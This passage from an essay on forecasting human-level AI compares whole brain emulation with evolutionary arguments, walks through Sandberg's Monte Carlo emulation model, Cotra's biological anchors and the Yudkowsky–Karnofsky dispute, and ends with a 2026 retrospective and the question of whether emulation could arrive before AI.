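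If emulation needs fine detail and intelligence evolves easily, the advantage shifts to the evolutionary argument. The arithmetic for emulating one brain would take about a million H100 chips at full efficiency, or a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. Measurement would probably be a bigger problem, because electron microscopes miss many of the properties such a model would need. The evolutionary argument would still be sound, provided that engineers could build intelligence without the fine detail.

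If emulation needs fine detail and intelligence is hard to evolve, neither argument gives much reason to expect AI soon. AI could still arrive by another route, because both arguments only offer reasons to think it achievable. Developers built the AI systems of 2026, for example, without scanning a brain or replaying evolution.

The evidence so far favors the first case but doesn't establish it. Shiu's fly model suggests that coarse detail is enough for some fast reflexes, and the intelligence of octopuses and crows suggests that at least part of the evolution of human intelligence was not extraordinarily difficult.

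### Detail that engineers can leave out

Some details of a brain may be necessary for copying it but not for producing intelligence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He accepts that uploading a particular human might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in extra detail. But he finds it wildly implausible that general intelligence uses all of those flows and that no simpler design would work.

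He also expects that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind that needs less computation than a brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so recognising something can involve no more than about 100 sequential steps. Brains compensate by running many processes at once. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. It can imitate 1,000 slow parallel processes by taking them in turn, but those processes generally can't imitate one fast sequence, because each step in the sequence may depend on the result of the last.

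Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for its computation. This is weaker evidence than his argument from speed, because the brain could run an efficient algorithm even if it sends signals wastefully. But even the argument from speed shows only that a more efficient design probably exists, not that anyone knows how to find it.

The computation needed for engineered AI might stay the same even if emulation turned out to need ten million times more. The main exception would be a detail of the brain whose function engineers also need. Yudkowsky allows that the slow chemistry of learning could involve a lot of important computation. Engineers would then need to produce the same kind of learning, though they wouldn't have to copy the chemistry.

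### What neuron models could show about luck

Shulman's slides raise the possibility that the common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans had an unusually promising brain, which evolution found only by luck. Emulation research could reduce part of this worry. A neuron might contain some subtle feature that evolution was very lucky to find and that engineers would struggle to invent. But if neuroscientists can write equations that reproduce everything important a neuron does, engineers can use those equations without repeating the search. Even if evolution needed a trillion planets to produce the first neuron, that would not be an obstacle to AI if Izhikevich's model, which needs 13 operations per millisecond, captures everything that matters about a neuron.

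If models of single neurons kept failing, both arguments would be weaker. Emulators would lack the component models they need, and supporters of the evolutionary argument could not rule out that neurons contain some essential feature that engineers haven't discovered. The success of Shiu's model, which uses identical integrate-and-fire neurons, is modest evidence that neurons have few such features, at least for reflexes. The neuropeptides missing from worm models are evidence against this.

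Good neuron models would not address every way evolution could have been lucky. The special feature of the ancestor's brain could have been the arrangement of its neurons, or the way its genes built them. The evolution of humans from apes could also have depended on a single lucky step. A working emulation of a human brain would avoid all these difficulties, but it would already be AI by Chalmers's definition, so nobody would need the evolutionary argument.

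### Emulation as a latest date

A human emulation would count as human-level AI, so human-level AI must arrive no later than emulation does. Forecasters can therefore use the probability of emulation by a given year as a minimum for the probability of human-level AI by that year.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was easier to assess than AI because it seemed to have a well-defined goal that engineers could reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could clearly measure how far AI was from success. They also thought even a small chance of emulation was worth studying because copyable brains could have very large economic effects, for which they cited Hanson's work. Their dates for a machine able to run an emulation at levels of detail 4 to 6 ranged from 2019 to 2087, depending on the level and the trend in computing.

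These dates covered only the computer. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience. His model draws its uncertain inputs at random for each of 100,000 scenarios and records the range of results. The inputs include a level of detail (usually close to level 5), a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a possible future for computing power, based on past trends but with an eventual limit.

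Serious research on scanning began at a random time in the following 30 years. Scanning then took about ten years, give or take ten, and the time needed for the neuroscience varied much more. Emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready.

Among the scenarios where emulation arrived, only 2.4% had it before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. But in 20% of all scenarios computers never became powerful enough, so the overall chance of emulation was about 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080.

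Sandberg repeated the calculation with different assumptions about computing power.

| Assumption about computing | Median date, if emulation arrives | Scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough |
|---|---|---|
| Main data, with an eventual limit | 2064 | 20% |
| Older data, with an eventual limit | 2059 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | None, given enough time |

Steady growth gives the latest date because it follows the slower long-term trend instead of the faster progress after 2000. Changing only the curve moves the median by up to 56 years. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses and recommends treating its predictions with great skepticism.

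He also assumed that a scan can be turned into a working model. He could not estimate the probability of this, or find a good basis for predicting how long the work would take. His result therefore gives a latest date for AI only if the least certain part of the emulation argument holds.

In Sandberg's model, computing was the final obstacle in 56% of the main scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If computing comes last, researchers should already have working emulations of smaller animals, which will give everyone plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of apparent stagnation. The situation in 2026 looks more like the second case, because a home computer is powerful enough to run a worm's nervous system, but nobody has a complete working model of one.

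*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) assesses the chances of emulation by 2063. It names tiny probes for collecting large amounts of neural data as one of the two most uncertain factors. This suggests that faster computers alone would not be enough.

### Biological anchors and Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra's 2020 forecast used brains and evolution differently, as the basis for hypotheses, or anchors, about how much computation transformative AI would require. For each anchor, she estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. The evolution anchor required the most. Her combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

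Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. In his view, the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing power but not of knowledge, and they hardly know how knowledge affects the computation needed. He thinks biology provides a single, not very useful data point, which is how much computation evolution needed using methods quite unlike ours.

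Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing power to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy very differently, and he expects them to use computation just as differently. In 1988, Moravec forecast that AI would arrive in about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached that level in 2008, and human-level AI did not follow.

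The energy comparison is a good objection to Moravec's forecast. A brain is proof that 20 watts is enough for some design, and that a certain amount of computation is enough, but neither fact helps someone who doesn't have the design. The objection is less effective against the evolution anchor, which includes the computation needed to find a design. Yudkowsky objects instead that this anchor is predictably far too high. He says its appeal was that it didn't require any idea of how to design a mind, and that researchers were bound to learn something better.

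Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who insists on biological anchors should at least use two: the computation evolution used to find brains and the computation needed to run one brain. As researchers learn more, the computation they need should fall from the first towards the second. He thinks gradient descent, the standard method of training artificial neural networks, had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. The ratio between the two anchors doesn't depend on the level of detail, because c cancels. But he considers both anchors bad and doesn't think this method can predict a date either.

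Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction, a distinction he had already made in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. By the time developers can afford one very expensive route to AI, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Cotra's report therefore gives a "soft upper bound", a date by which AI will probably have arrived, even if nobody builds it the way she described. Cotra, however, treated her median as a central estimate, because she thought other considerations pushed the date later.

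Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, arguing that a resource-intensive method sets no upper bound if it doesn't lead to AI at all. In 2021 he suspected that simply enlarging a system like GPT-3 would stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar to GPT-3 would probably work, given decades of further innovation. Yudkowsky also conceded that he couldn't consistently use the same grounds both to deny that Cotra's date was an upper bound and to call it predictably too late. He instead said that very little could be learned from the biological estimates, and that he expected AI sooner for separate reasons.

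Evolution has produced intelligence at least once, so the objection that a route might not work applies less to it than to GPT-3. But evolution may have succeeded by luck, so the strength of this bound depends on how much we can infer from one planet.

Yudkowsky also mentioned Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years, and that he thought Moravec's forecast looked impressive compared with the common assumption that AI was nowhere close. His reply is a reasonable defence of making such forecasts, but it doesn't show that biology made them good.

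### How the forecast has fared

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concluded that Cotra had been right to expect AI to improve smoothly with more computation, but that her median forecast now looked about 20 years too late. Her largest error was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but later data suggested 200%.

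Alexander took these figures from the forecaster John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. Crox counted both better algorithms and growth in computing power, and found that effective computation was growing 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years to close at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 revision of Cotra's model and got a median of 2030 instead of 2043.

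Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky was completely right. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date looks correct, but that the fundamentally new approach to AI he expected has yet to appear. Systems descended from GPT-3 can now do tasks that take people hours, so Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to suspect that progress would soon stop. This was not a clean test of his suspicion, because developers have also changed how they train and use these systems.

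The estimate based on evolution contributed little to whatever success the forecast had. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only an anchor based on the human brain barely changes the result. He acknowledges that the choice of anchors may have worked partly by luck. The error in Cotra's date came from her estimate of how fast people improve algorithms, which nobody could have learned from biology.

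### Whether emulation could come first

By 2026, the expected date of emulation was no longer a very useful upper bound on when AI would arrive. According to Alexander, most current forecasts put human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Schons's most optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and he thinks it could take decades longer. He began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, hoping that systems based on human brains would share human values. He is now less sure that emulation will help, because AI is developing so quickly.

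AI could make emulation arrive sooner by taking over the proofreading of brain maps, designing experiments, and looking for the rules by which synapses change. If superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, did all the thinking, only physical delays would remain.

If such a system existed tomorrow and its owners wanted a human emulation as quickly as possible, they would first have to measure how neurons change over hours and days, and neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. The owners would then want to scan and emulate at least one mouse, to check that their scans recorded everything the model needed. Finally, they would have to scan a person's brain. If they could combine today's fastest suitable light microscopes with tissue expansion fine enough to trace neurons, the scan would take a year with about 16,000 microscopes, or three months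 with about 64,000.

These steps might take six months if everything worked the first time, but more than a year seems more likely. Accurate molecular simulations could replace some of the laboratory work, but nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. On this timetable, emulation could catch up only if superintelligence stopped developing for a year or more.

The first emulations would also be expensive to run. At $2 an hour for each chip, the 20,000 chips for a coarse model would cost $40,000 an hour. If emulation needed fine detail and a million chips, it would cost $2 million an hour. Existing AI systems already do many kinds of intellectual work for far less, so people would need a particular reason to emulate a human mind, such as preserving a specific person.

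If emulation can arrive early only with help from advanced AI, its early date can't also be evidence that AI will arrive. A forecaster who wants an independent latest date for AI has to assume that AI gives emulation little help, which makes the date later and the bound weaker.

Emulation might still come first if governments stopped the development of more capable AI but allowed brain research to continue. The length of pause needed would depend on what AI could already do when the pause began. If AI could already run the laboratories and check the maps, a few years might be enough. If it couldn't, the research would follow something like Schons's timetable, and the pause would have to last for decades.
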